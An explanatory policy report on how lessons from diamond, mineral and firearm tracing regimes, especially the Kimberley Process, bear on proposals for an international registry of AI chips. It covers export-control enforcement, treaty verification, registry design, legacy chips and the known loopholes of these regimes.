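# Lessons from diamond, mineral and firearm tracing for a global registry of AI chips

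## What tracing regimes do and why one is proposed for AI chips

A tracing regime is a set of rules, records and checks for showing where a good came from or where it went. Governments and trade bodies run such regimes for rough diamonds, for minerals used in electronics, and for firearms. Several are at least two decades old, and investigators have documented in some detail how goods escaped them. Researchers and campaigners now propose a similar regime for AI chips. Its core would be a chip registry, an international database of each chip's identity, owner and location. Holders would have to update the registry at every transfer.

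### AI chips and the two purposes of a registry

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk put the price of an H100 or its predecessor at $10,000 to $40,000, and distinguished such chips from the weaker ones in cars and household appliances. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), leading systems each contain more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city.

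The number of chips matters because more computing power has tended to produce more capable AI. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, calls the growth of computing power a crucial ingredient in better AI. Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's speed and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

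The largest data centre in late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, held about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and the size of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents through 2025. By the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images, permits and public disclosures to locate roughly a quarter of that capacity at specific sites. The location of most of the hardware is not publicly known, although a wider search would find more because Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first and concentrated on the United States.

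One purpose of a registry is to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, who blamed part of the problem on how the chips are sold. Chip designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may first go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. US officials look for violations in trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad, but none of these provides a running list of who holds which chip.

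The export rules that a registry would help enforce are also more complicated than a ban on shipping to one country. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case licensing for certain chips bound for China. Guidance from May 2026, summarised in a legal note on Mondaq, confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when those companies take delivery elsewhere. A chip can therefore be in a permitted country but held by a company that is not permitted to have it, which is why the proposals cover owners as well as locations. Some tracking has already begun without a registry. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires specialist AI cloud companies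 outside the United States to use its software to prove where their chips are.

The other purpose is to verify an international agreement limiting AI development, if governments ever sign one. A draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have member states locate existing AI chips and track new ones as factories produce them. According to the draft, this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them.

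Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compared counting chips with looking for data centres and preferred counting chips. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a violator might not need a large, conspicuous data centre. Covert data centres may also be hard to detect. The chip supply chain is narrow, and inspectors could start their count at the factory.

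Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that checks developed for export controls could later help to monitor such an agreement. The overlap is only partial, because export controls concern chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, whereas an agreement would probably have to cover chips that never leave their designer's country. The likely violators also differ. Avellar and Grunewald expect checks on export documents, used alone, to work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication, while Scher and Thiergart assume a well-resourced government that has decided to violate the agreement.

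### Tracing to an origin and tracing to a destination

Diamond and mineral schemes prove origin in order to keep forbidden goods out of lawful markets. A buyer near the end of the supply chain, such as a jeweller or an electronics company, wants evidence that a stone or a consignment of metal did not come from a mine that funds an armed group. The usual way to cheat is laundering, which means giving forbidden goods the papers, tags or records of permitted ones. In a guide to tracing timber, palm oil and similar commodities, the conservation organisation WWF (2026) describes how a processor mixes unacceptable material with compliant material and uses the documents for the compliant part to disguise the rest.

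Firearm and chip tracing schemes track where goods end up. A rifle or an AI chip is normally lawful when it leaves the factory, so these schemes aim to prevent diversion, the passing of a lawfully made or sold item to someone not allowed to have it. *Diversion Analysis Framework* (Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues, 2023), a guide for governments that control arms transfers, stresses that diversion can happen at any point in the transfer chain, including transit, storage and later resale. Goods are often diverted through a transit state, a country they pass through between seller and final holder, and resold or relabelled on the way.

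An item can be diverted without physically moving. A United Nations (2020) expert paper on ammunition acknowledged that diversion has no universally agreed definition, but included both administrative and physical movement into illicit hands. On that reading, a chip that stays in its rack has been diverted if a forbidden company quietly takes control of the data centre.

Lessons from diamond tracing may not apply to AI chips. A smuggled diamond is worth most in a lawful market, so its holder must at some point present papers to a customs officer or a buyer, and either can refuse the stone. A smuggled chip works just as well in a forbidden data centre without papers, and its new owner has no reason to show it to anyone. A certificate system copied from diamonds would do little to stop chip smuggling unless chip holders had to return to the supplier for something, such as repairs or software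 updates, that the supplier could refuse for unregistered chips.

The evidence also differs. A laundered diamond stays on the market, where an auditor can still examine it and its papers. When a chip is diverted, the only evidence is that it is missing, and an auditor can discover that only by checking where it should be.

Other differences make chips easier to trace. Smelters mix ore from many mines into metal that has no individual identity, whereas guns and chips leave the factory with serial numbers and remain separate items. WWF recommends tracking items by individual number where possible, and by batch where processing mixes materials. If a mineral scheme failed because it could not keep sources apart, its failure is weak evidence against a chip registry. Bribed officials or a false first entry in the record, however, could undermine a chip registry as well.

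The two directions of tracing also overlap somewhat. An agreement limiting AI would raise the question of where chips came from as well as where they went, because every chip in a declared data centre would have to be matched to declared production.

### The five parts of a tracing regime

Any tracing regime, whether it traces goods back to their source or forward to their current holder, needs an identifier, a record, a duty to report transfers, a check against the physical goods, and a penalty. Each part can fail in its own way. In a hypothetical case, a factory makes chip number 7302 and a server builder mounts it in a machine. A distributor ships the machine to a reseller in another country that has a contract to supply a university there.

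The identifier, the number 7302, ties a database entry to one physical object. It fails when somebody removes the number or puts it on a different object, because the entry then no longer matches the right item. Chips have a fairly good start here because manufacturers already give them unique numbers, which the Asterisk essay describes as relatively hard to remove.

The registry's record for chip 7302 lists its owner and location. Over time, the entries should form a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held the chip from its origin to the present. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would extend that record to the chip's destruction. A false entry can make later entries unreliable. If the university's order is forged and the distributor copies the details in good faith, every later entry rests on a customer that never ordered anything. Missing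 entries are also a danger. WWF argues for making records at each handover because reconstructing them afterwards goes badly. One leather brand that tried to trace its sources ended up with more than 50,000 farms that might have supplied it, few of which actually had.

The duty to report obliges each seller to notify the registry when chip 7302 changes hands. If the reseller sells the chip and reports nothing, the registry continues to show it in the reseller's warehouse, and the entry looks normal. The duty is weakest where the trade is spread across many sellers. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors of AI chips, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describe the resellers as numerous smaller firms operating worldwide.

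The check is a person or a technical test confirming that 7302 is where the registry lists it. It fails when nobody examines the goods themselves, either because an auditor only compares documents or because no one comes. A check also depends on the record. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a list of which chips should be there. US export filings show cumulative shipments, not a site's current stock, and the general US record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

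The penalty applies when an inspector visits the warehouse and chip 7302 is gone. It fails when nobody responsible can be punished. The reseller may have closed. If it is abroad, it is still liable under US law, but a criminal case depends on extradition, which its country may refuse. The chip's designer and the server builder are liable under US law for a resale only if they had "knowledge" of the planned diversion, a standard that includes a duty to inquire when a transaction raises red flags. An international registry would have even less direct power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) acknowledges that such a body might have no formal authority over states, and proposes that it issue warnings that national regulators and suppliers could act on.

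### Finding gaps in trade figures and stock counts

Inspectors cannot open every crate. Two arithmetical methods help them decide where to look, and both recur in the history of diamonds and minerals.

Mirror statistics compare what one country reports exporting with what its partner reports importing. Suppose country A reports sending 1,000 AI chips to country B in a year, and B reports receiving 700 from A. An analyst might break down the difference like this (all the numbers are invented):

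| | Chips |
|---|---|
| A's reported exports to B | 1,000 |
| B's reported imports from A | 700 |
| Gap | 300 |
| Left A in December, reached B in January | 120 |
| Made in country C and re-exported by A; B lists them under C | 100 |
| Entered B inside servers, under the product code for computers | 50 |
| Unexplained | 30 |

Nine-tenths of the gap has an innocent explanation. Comparing the value of the shipments instead of the number of chips would add another source of disagreement, because exporters usually report the price of the goods at the border of departure, while importers add freight and insurance. If A values each chip at $25,000 and B at $25,500, the 700 chips on which both countries agree still appear as $17.5 million in A's records and $17.85 million in B's.

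The 30 unexplained chips may be the result of smuggling or a clerk's mistake. *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations* (Geourjon, Laporte and Montagnat-Rentier, 2023), an International Monetary Fund manual, stresses that a discrepancy is a reason to investigate and that only a formal customs check can establish fraud. It reports that one customs administration attributed 15 per cent of the duties and taxes it recovered after clearing goods to audits that began with such a discrepancy.

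The manual also advises analysts to look for flows that appear in only the export or the import records. Exports with no matching import may mean that goods were diverted from their declared route. Imports with no matching export may mean that somebody lied about the country of origin, which is a form of laundering.

Two countries' trade records can differ by billions of dollars without any wrongdoing. OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) reports that in 2024 the value of semiconductors that the United States recorded exporting to Mexico differed by about $10.2 billion from the value that Mexico recorded importing from the United States. The gap came from re-exports, for which American statisticians recorded Mexico as the last known destination, while Mexican statisticians recorded the countries that had made the chips.

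This is a serious limitation for AI chips, because re-exports are concentrated in trading hubs, where smugglers can easily resell goods. Re-exports make up roughly 90 per cent of Hong Kong's exports, and the OECD also names Singapore as a major hub. Only about 30 per cent of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports. Geourjon and colleagues advise waiting at least a full year for complete figures. Even the most detailed product code used worldwide covers a group of products, and when analysts add categories together, an excess in one product can cancel a shortfall in another.

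Quantity reconciliation checks whether a single firm or site's opening stock plus what it received equals what it shipped, what remains and known losses. It needs no foreign data. A warehouse that starts the year with 200 chips, receives 1,000, ships 1,050 and scraps 10 should have 140 left. If only 110 are there, 30 are unaccounted for. For minerals, the warning sign is often a surplus. A plant that takes in 100 tonnes of ore and normally loses a tenth in cleaning should ship 90 tonnes. If it ships 110, the extra 20 tonnes probably came from an unrecorded source.

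Reconciliation can turn up gaps with innocent causes, such as chips away for repair or ore that weighed more because it was wet. It can also miss a swap, because the totals still balance after someone replaces one item with another. For goods with serial numbers, a count is therefore much more useful when the person counting reads those numbers.

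## What a global registry of AI chips would record

Since 2023, researchers have published several designs for the chip list that an inspector would need. All would link AI chips to a holder or a location, but they differ on who should keep the records, how many chips a buyer may own without reporting them, and who may see the results.

### How the idea developed

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design for a registry, a directory linking each AI chip's unique number to its owner. The directory was part of a plan to let governments verify limits on the training of AI models. Chips would keep traces of the training they had done, and inspectors would examine a random sample of each company's chips. The inspectors would need to know about every chip the company owned, because otherwise it could train a forbidden model on undeclared chips and offer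 the rest for inspection.

Later that year Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a national registry for export control in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. Owners of exported chips would report every resale, loss and destruction to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export rules. Every two weeks BIS would choose chips at random and tell their owners to present them at short notice, perhaps by mailing them to a nearby US government trade office.

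*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described an international registry and listed questions that governments should settle before building one, such as whether corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse the data and whether small buyers could stay out of the registry. Scher and Thiergart (2024) divided the work into two tasks. Governments would first locate the chips, through inspections or at the factory, and then monitor them with cameras or on-chip mechanisms.

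Since 2025, most proposals for a chip registry have been part of larger plans to limit AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agreement among states that would start with unique chip numbers and a registry of transfers, then add a chain of custody and hardware safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes two separate records. Factories would report production volumes, specifications and sales to a supply registry, and a second database would track each finished chip's owner, location and declared use. It also cites US conflict-minerals law as a precedent for tracing the components that go into chips.

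The most detailed rules are in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to destroy humanity, and would create an international agency to track AI chips. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a ban, published a later version as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

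### One chip from factory to scrap

This account uses the hypothetical chip 7302 to show what these designs would record. It combines the proposals because no single one covers every step in detail.

During fabrication, a chip is one of several dozen on a silicon wafer and has no serial number yet, so the factory would report wafers rather than individual chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that inspectors could compare this report with the factory's own output logs, but a dishonest factory could falsify both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes putting instruments on the production machines and monitoring for undeclared purchases of materials. It says factories are unlikely to make unregistered "ghost chips", but does not rule it out.

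The next step is cutting the wafer into chips. Quantity reconciliation is weaker here because some chips on every wafer are defective. Suppose a factory cuts 1,000 wafers into 60 chips each and 70 per cent of the chips work. It should send on 42,000. If it reports that only 68 per cent work, it can divert 1,200 good chips and its books still balance. An outsider could notice only by examining the rejects or the test results.

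A packaging plant joins the chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, then enters the number 7302 and the model in the registry. Packaging plants are less concentrated than advanced chip factories, so Shavit wants secure transport between the two, with the most recent holder responsible for anything that goes missing. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, two or three companies dominate production of the memory. Inspectors who know how much those companies delivered can independently check the plant's entries by estimating how many chips it could have finished.

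Each chip's identifier should be hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software, according to *OHGOOD*, a proposal on the web forum LessWrong for a non-profit register of chip owners. One way to do this is to build a secret cryptographic key into the chip, so that the chip can prove its identity by signing a message.

**Server assembly.** The server builder links chip 7302 to the serial number of a server that contains, say, seven other AI chips. Inspectors can compare the builder's chip purchases with the servers it ships, and can open a server to read the chip numbers inside. The draft treaty would extend production monitoring through this stage.

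**Distribution.** When the distributor sells the server, the registry would record the new owner. *OHGOOD* would require the buyer to confirm the transfer, since a seller could otherwise claim to have delivered chips that it kept or sold elsewhere. Both sides would have to prove their identity and name the people who ultimately control them, and the update would be due within about seven days. The forged university order described earlier would fail at this point unless the forger had also opened an account in the university's name. Customs and shipping documents provide a further check. Under the stricter draft treaty, a government would have to announce each transfer at least 14 days beforehand, and the transfer could go ahead only if the agency had a chance to observe it.

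**Installation.** The data centre's operator reports that 7302 has arrived, and the government adds it to the national register. Under the draft treaty, the register would list the location, type, quantity and interconnections of the chips, with serial numbers "where available". It would not list the owner, which an export-control registry would almost certainly need. Inspectors can visit the site, compare its electricity use with its declared chips, or test a chip's location remotely. *OHGOOD* proposes also recording who rents the chip, because a cloud company's customer may control what a chip does without owning it.

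**Resale.** The operator replaces its servers after a few years and sells chip 7302. The reporting rules are the same as for the first sale, but the new buyer may be a small firm that has never used the registry. If the chip goes to a low-risk owner, *OHGOOD* would stop tracking it and keep only a reference such as the retailer's order number. A high-risk organisation that later bought the chip would have to register it again.

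**Failure and destruction.** CNAS estimated that about 5 per cent of Nvidia A100s, the model before the H100, fail each year in intensive use. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would report around 5,000 failures a year, and a dishonest operator could add some working chips to the list and sell them. To address this, the draft treaty would count a broken chip as a working one until the agency had certified its destruction, so the entry for 7302 would stay open until then. Agency staff would oversee the destruction, and owners could not salvage parts without permission.

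### Operator, unit, threshold and readers

The designs differ most on four choices.

| Proposal | Operator | Unit registered | What may stay out | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Consortium of governments | Chip | Individuals' purchases, while they remain few | Governments that verify compliance |
| CNAS | US export-control agency | Exported chip | Possibly purchases of eight or fewer | The agency |
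| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | International technical body | Factory output, then each chip | Chips below a performance standard | The body and national regulators |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | International agency | Cluster, with its chips' serial numbers | Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents | The agency, under confidentiality rules |
| *OHGOOD* | International non-profit | Chip | Chips with low-risk owners | Everyone, by default |

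A national operator could start sooner. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed a US registry before the 2024 election, calculated that the government would need only two or three American companies to register new chips, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market. Later sales would be harder to register, because the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It could extend the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad, and cut off companies that refused to report, but Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this as American overreach.

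Proposals for an international operator differ on who would control it. The draft treaty has a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and a majority of the council would have to approve any surprise inspection. The later version begins with only the United States and China on the council, on the grounds that their participation is essential and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

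The unit of registration determines what kind of cheating an inspector can notice. The treaty's allowance for missing serial numbers leaves a gap, because an inspector who can only count chips would not notice if one were swapped for another. None of the proposals makes the server its main unit. Registering servers would mean fewer entries, but technicians replace failed chips inside them, and an inspector could learn nothing about the replacement from the server's number.

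The treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents follows from its limits on training. Governments would have to report training runs above 10²² arithmetic operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s can perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, a realistic if optimistic rate, they would reach 10²² in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, the commentary on this part of the treaty, concludes that training up to the prohibited level on one unregistered cluster would be impractical. It adds that few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

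Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, challenged the assumption that a violator would use one cluster. Rahman simulated training runs spread across many small sites that communicate over ordinary internet connections. Two simulated clusters of 16 H100s passed 10²⁴ operations within about two years, using hardware worth $1.6 million. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so this result is only a modest extrapolation. Results for much larger models are less certain.

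Rahman also found that a threshold based on speed alone favours chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s with 80 gigabytes each count as 15.76 H100-equivalents and stay below the threshold, although they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s. The extra memory allows each site to train a larger model. Rahman proposed registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. In the simulation, this forced a violator to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and raised the cost of a training run of 10²⁵ operations by about half.

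*OHGOOD* sets out several options for who could see the data. Each state could see only the chips on its own territory, member states could see one another's, approved researchers could apply for access, or anyone could read the whole register. It favours publication, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. Publication would let journalists and rival companies spot false entries, but would also show them how much computing power each company had bought.

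### Chips sold before the registry opens

A registry that records chips at the factory would miss those made before the registry opened. When Shavit raised this problem in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit doubted that governments could find them all. Epoch AI puts sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so the task is probably much larger now.

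The draft treaty would give each member 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit an opening register. Members would then update the register at least every 90 days. According to the commentary on Article V, governments would examine distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, require owners to report their chips, and send in the police where they suspect concealment. The commentary describes sites with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably easy. It lists sites with 1,000 as uncertain and those with fewer than 100 as very difficult.

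The commentary also considers a staged inventory. Governments would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would let inspectors build up capacity but also give a dishonest government more time to hide its chips.

Sales records could provide a rough check on the total. Suppose vendors sold 100,000 AI chips to a country before the treaty, and the country declares 93,000. Some of the missing 7,000 may be in small clusters that owners need not register. Others may have gone abroad or failed, and nobody issued destruction certificates before the treaty. At the 5 per cent failure rate that CNAS estimated, breakdowns alone would remove about 5,000 chips in a year. But 5,000 chips are also enough for more than 300 clusters of 16, so an inspector could not ignore the gap.

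The treaty's drafters considered registering every loose chip and decided against it. They expect few to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters, and they rely on whistleblowers to report new ones. Smuggling makes that expectation doubtful. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a later CNAS paper by Grunewald and Fist, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips may have reached China illegally in 2024. The holders of these chips have already evaded export controls and may not report them voluntarily.

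Shavit hoped that older, unregistered chips would matter less as newer ones came out. Rahman's results give two reasons to doubt this. In the simulations, the A100 was often the best choice for a violator because it is cheap and plentiful and has a large memory. Developers can also combine different chips in one training run, so a company could use its registered chips for most of a run and add older, unregistered ones to push the total past the legal limit. Many chips already in use also cannot support remote location checks, and Rahman expects this gap to last as long as those chips remain useful.

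A treaty that slows AI development could also keep chips useful for longer. The computing speed that a dollar buys has been growing by about 37 per cent a year, which makes it nearly five times as high after five years. Rahman assumed growth of 6 per cent a year under the treaty, or only about a third over five years. Old chips would still wear out, but owners would have less reason to replace working ones.

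### Objections and the proposers' replies

Companies may object that a registry would expose trade secrets. The draft treaty would require the agency to protect commercial and state secrets, and inspectors could pass on only information relevant to the treaty. The later version accepts that verification could still leak sensitive information but considers it worth the risk. Most of the risk comes from monitoring what chips do, which may involve access to a company's code and data. A list of chips and their locations reveals less, although the location of a military data centre may itself be secret.

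Privacy is more of a concern for small buyers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues in response that governments could limit tracking to certain chips or large quantities, and that they already monitor many economic transactions. American businesses, for instance, must report cash payments above $10,000.

CNAS estimated that BIS could run a pilot for less than $1 million and a full programme for about $11 million a year. The estimate is low because inspectors would check only a small random sample. Suppose that smugglers have diverted 10,000 of 1 million registered chips, or 1 per cent. Each random check would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the diverted chips, so the chance that *n* checks all miss is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about 10 per cent at 229 checks. Two rounds a year, each with a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one diverted chip, would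 therefore need about 460 checks in total.

This calculation applies only to chips on the register, because inspectors can draw only the numbers recorded there. The estimate also leaves out the owners' cost of reporting transfers, and a treaty agency with inspectors permanently on site would need far more money. Even the smaller American programme might strain BIS, which Convergence Analysis described as severely underfunded.

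A state could refuse to take part. Shavit accepted that the system depends on continuing consent, and argued that governments would agree because they would gain assurance about their rivals. The draft treaty would press states to join by denying AI chips to those that stay out. *OHGOOD* suggests a refundable deposit, which would need cooperation only from chip producers. A producer might pay 5 per cent of a chip's price, and the registered owner would collect the money in five yearly instalments. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000 and each instalment $400. An unclaimed instalment would also be a sign that the chip might have changed hands without a report. However, the deposit is too small to stop serious smuggling, since anyone who could resell the chip for more than 5 per cent above the list price would still profit after losing the deposit.

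Denying chips to a country works only if that country cannot make its own, and China can make them. Rahman's list of clusters that would escape registration includes 49 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, which together are equivalent to 15.84 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* addresses this by making China a founding member. The earlier draft treaty would also require production to stop at any factory the agency could not monitor. Shavit argued that other countries could detect a new factory by tracking sales of the lithography machines that print circuits on wafers.

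These answers may weaken with time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that the period in which a few companies dominate advanced chip production may be ending. A basic registry could start before that period ends, but the paper cites estimates that stronger controls inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with those controls would take another four years to become widespread.

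Omitting Chinese chips matters little for controls on American exports, but a registry used to enforce an agreement to limit AI would have to include them. A Huawei chip can go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre without passing through any company that reports to an American registry.

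## Diamond certificates under the Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process is an international forum that certifies rough diamonds. Governments are its members, and diamond companies and campaign groups attend as observers. In the 1990s rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo paid for their wars partly by selling diamonds. *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* (Smillie, 2005) estimates that these diamonds made up to 15 per cent of world output in the late 1990s. Negotiations began in 2000, and the certification scheme came into force on 1 January 2003.

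The idea of certifying diamonds came from United Nations sanctions. In June 1998 the Security Council banned exports of Angolan diamonds unless the government had certified their origin. Van Bockstael's *Why Kimberley Process Certificates Lack a Standard Format and Layout* describes Angola's first certificate as a photocopied form with no security features. Sierra Leone's certificate of October 2000 was far better. It had an encrypted digital copy, and importing countries had to confirm that they had received the stones. The Kimberley negotiators kept the confirmation step but let each government design its own certificate. A last attempt to agree on a common layout, in Ottawa in early 2002, turned into an argument about the logo. Customs officers have complained that the variety of certificates makes fakes harder to spot.

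The scheme's founding document, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), requires every shipment of rough diamonds that crosses a border to have a government certificate and travel in a tamper-resistant container. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another, and they commit to publishing trade figures every quarter and production figures every six months. IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberly Process* (2013) explains that a country that joins makes a political commitment, rather than a treaty commitment, to pass laws that meet the minimum standards, and those laws bind its traders. The scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the European Union counts as one participant.

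Participants also check one another. Each reports on how it applies the rules, and the others can send a review team where they see credible signs of serious non-compliance. The country under review must consent to the visit and to the team's size and composition. The team's report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website, and participants should keep compliance matters strictly confidential. They make all decisions by consensus. The draft AI treaty is stricter because it puts surprise inspections to a majority vote.

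### One parcel from mine to polishing

A hypothetical parcel of 1,000 carats, worth $200,000, comes from small diggings in Sierra Leone. The Kimberley Process's founding document recommends, but does not require, that governments license miners and dealers and make dealers keep records of their purchases for five years. The parcel's records may therefore begin with whatever a local dealer chooses to report. If someone takes a stone from a rebel-held pit to a licensed dealer, the stone looks like any other from then on.

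The exporter takes the parcel to a government office, where officials check it, seal it and validate a certificate. The certificate has a unique number and lists the exporter and importer, the weight, the value in dollars and the number of parcels. It names Sierra Leone as the country of origin, because all the stones come from there. It does not describe the individual diamonds, and the scheme defines a parcel as diamonds packed together "that are not individualised". The only serial number is on the certificate, so anyone who can open the container unnoticed can swap the stones for others of similar weight and value.

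In this example the parcel goes to Antwerp, where a single Diamond Office handles all of Belgium's checks. Officials there may open every container or use a risk analysis to choose which ones to open. If the contents match the certificate, the officials confirm this within ten working days, and Sierra Leone receives a notice with the certificate number, the weight and the number of parcels. If the contents do not match, the officials detain the shipment.

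After import, traders may sell the stones and mix them with others. The Responsible Jewellery Council's *KPCS and SoW Training* describes the industry's safeguard for this stage, which is a warranty on each invoice that the diamonds come from legitimate sources. The Antwerp dealer sorts the parcel by size and quality, then combines 300 carats of it with 700 carats of similar stones from Botswana and Angola. To send the new parcel to India, the dealer needs a European certificate, which requires "conclusive evidence" that the stones entered lawfully. If the dealer belongs to an approved trade association, officials may accept the dealer's own signed declaration as that evidence.

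More than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds go through Indian cutting and polishing workshops, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). When a parcel of rough diamonds arrives from Europe, Indian officials check it and confirm its arrival to the European authorities. The scheme covers only diamonds that are unworked or have had the simplest shaping, so once a cutter has polished the stones, they can cross any border without a Kimberley certificate.

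### Forgery, mixing, undervaluation and cutting

Forged certificates get the most press attention. In *Although False KP Certificates Are Rare, Industry Caution Is Still Recommended*, Van Bockstael counted seven public alerts about them in 2015, 16 in each of the next three years and seven in 2019. Governments issued about 302,000 certificates over those five years, or roughly 4,900 for every alert.

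Some forgeries were crude. One that surfaced in 2015 purported to be from Kenya, which was not a participant. Another, in 2016, purported to be from the United Kingdom, which was then in the European Union and could not issue its own certificates. National Kimberley offices typically discover forgeries when a dealer asks about a document. Import confirmation catches others, because the supposed issuer receives a slip for a certificate it never issued.

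Van Bockstael, who wrote as chair of the scheme's diamond experts and of an industry committee, argued that this loop makes the low count credible. It probably does for forged certificates that travel with real stones. But most of the fakes were image files that swindlers used to sell diamonds they did not have, so the alerts mainly concern fraud against dealers. A smuggler who can get a genuine certificate for conflict diamonds has no need to forge one. A chip registry would have the same weakness if a chip's first entry were false.

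Dealers can get a genuine certificate for smuggled diamonds by mixing them with legal ones. A dealer in a trading hub could lawfully import 1,000 carats, sell 100 of them to a local workshop without recording the sale, and replace them with 100 smuggled carats. The totals would still balance, and the dealer could export the parcel as "mixed origin". The certificate would look the same as one from a mining country. One proposal during the negotiations was a separate "Certificate of Legitimacy" for countries without mines, but participants decided to give every shipment the same kind of document.

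Under the Kimberley Process, participants may list the countries of origin on certificates for mixed parcels, but they don't have to. The founding document requires a country of origin only for unmixed parcels. At the May 2024 meeting, a vast majority of those present supported listing the countries on mixed parcels too, as a step beyond the minimum requirements, according to World Diamond Council's *Provenance transparency together with digitalization mark a significant step* (2024). Krawitz, in *How to define conflict diamonds?*, accordingly refers to a 2024 decision "allowing" participants to list the countries, while IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, a joint statement by campaign groups, correctly says that certificates need not specify them.

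The European Union requires mixed certificates for its imports to list the countries of origin, with an exemption for some older stock, according to the *EU Import Guidelines* (2025) of AWDC, the Antwerp diamond industry's association. A dealer in Dubai can thus send an unspecified mixture to India but not to Antwerp. The list's accuracy still depends on the exporter's records, because an official who opens the parcel cannot match each stone to a country.

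Undervaluation is harder to detect. If the Sierra Leonean exporter declares the $200,000 parcel at $120,000, the government loses tax on $80,000, and a related company in a trading hub can take the profit when it resells the stones at their real price. A false value also makes the certificate a weaker check on the goods, because officials used to accepting $120 a carat for stones worth $200 are less likely to notice when somebody swaps in different ones. Ahmed Bin Sulayem, who chaired the scheme in 2024 and 2025, treats undervaluation as a serious loophole. In *Beyond consensus*, he calls fair valuation part of the "first line of defence" and recommends independent price benchmarks.

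Outsiders find it difficult to tell from trade figures whether rough diamonds were invoiced at their true value. In the 2025 figures on the Kimberley Process website, one participant, apparently the United Arab Emirates, imported rough diamonds worth $7.16 billion and exported rough diamonds worth $9.28 billion, although it has no diamond mines. The $2.1 billion difference may be legitimate, since dealers can charge more for sorted stones and can sell from old stock. Under-invoicing in the mining countries would produce the same difference. Comparing the carats imported and exported would reveal sales from stock, but it could not distinguish a sorter's profit from under-invoicing.

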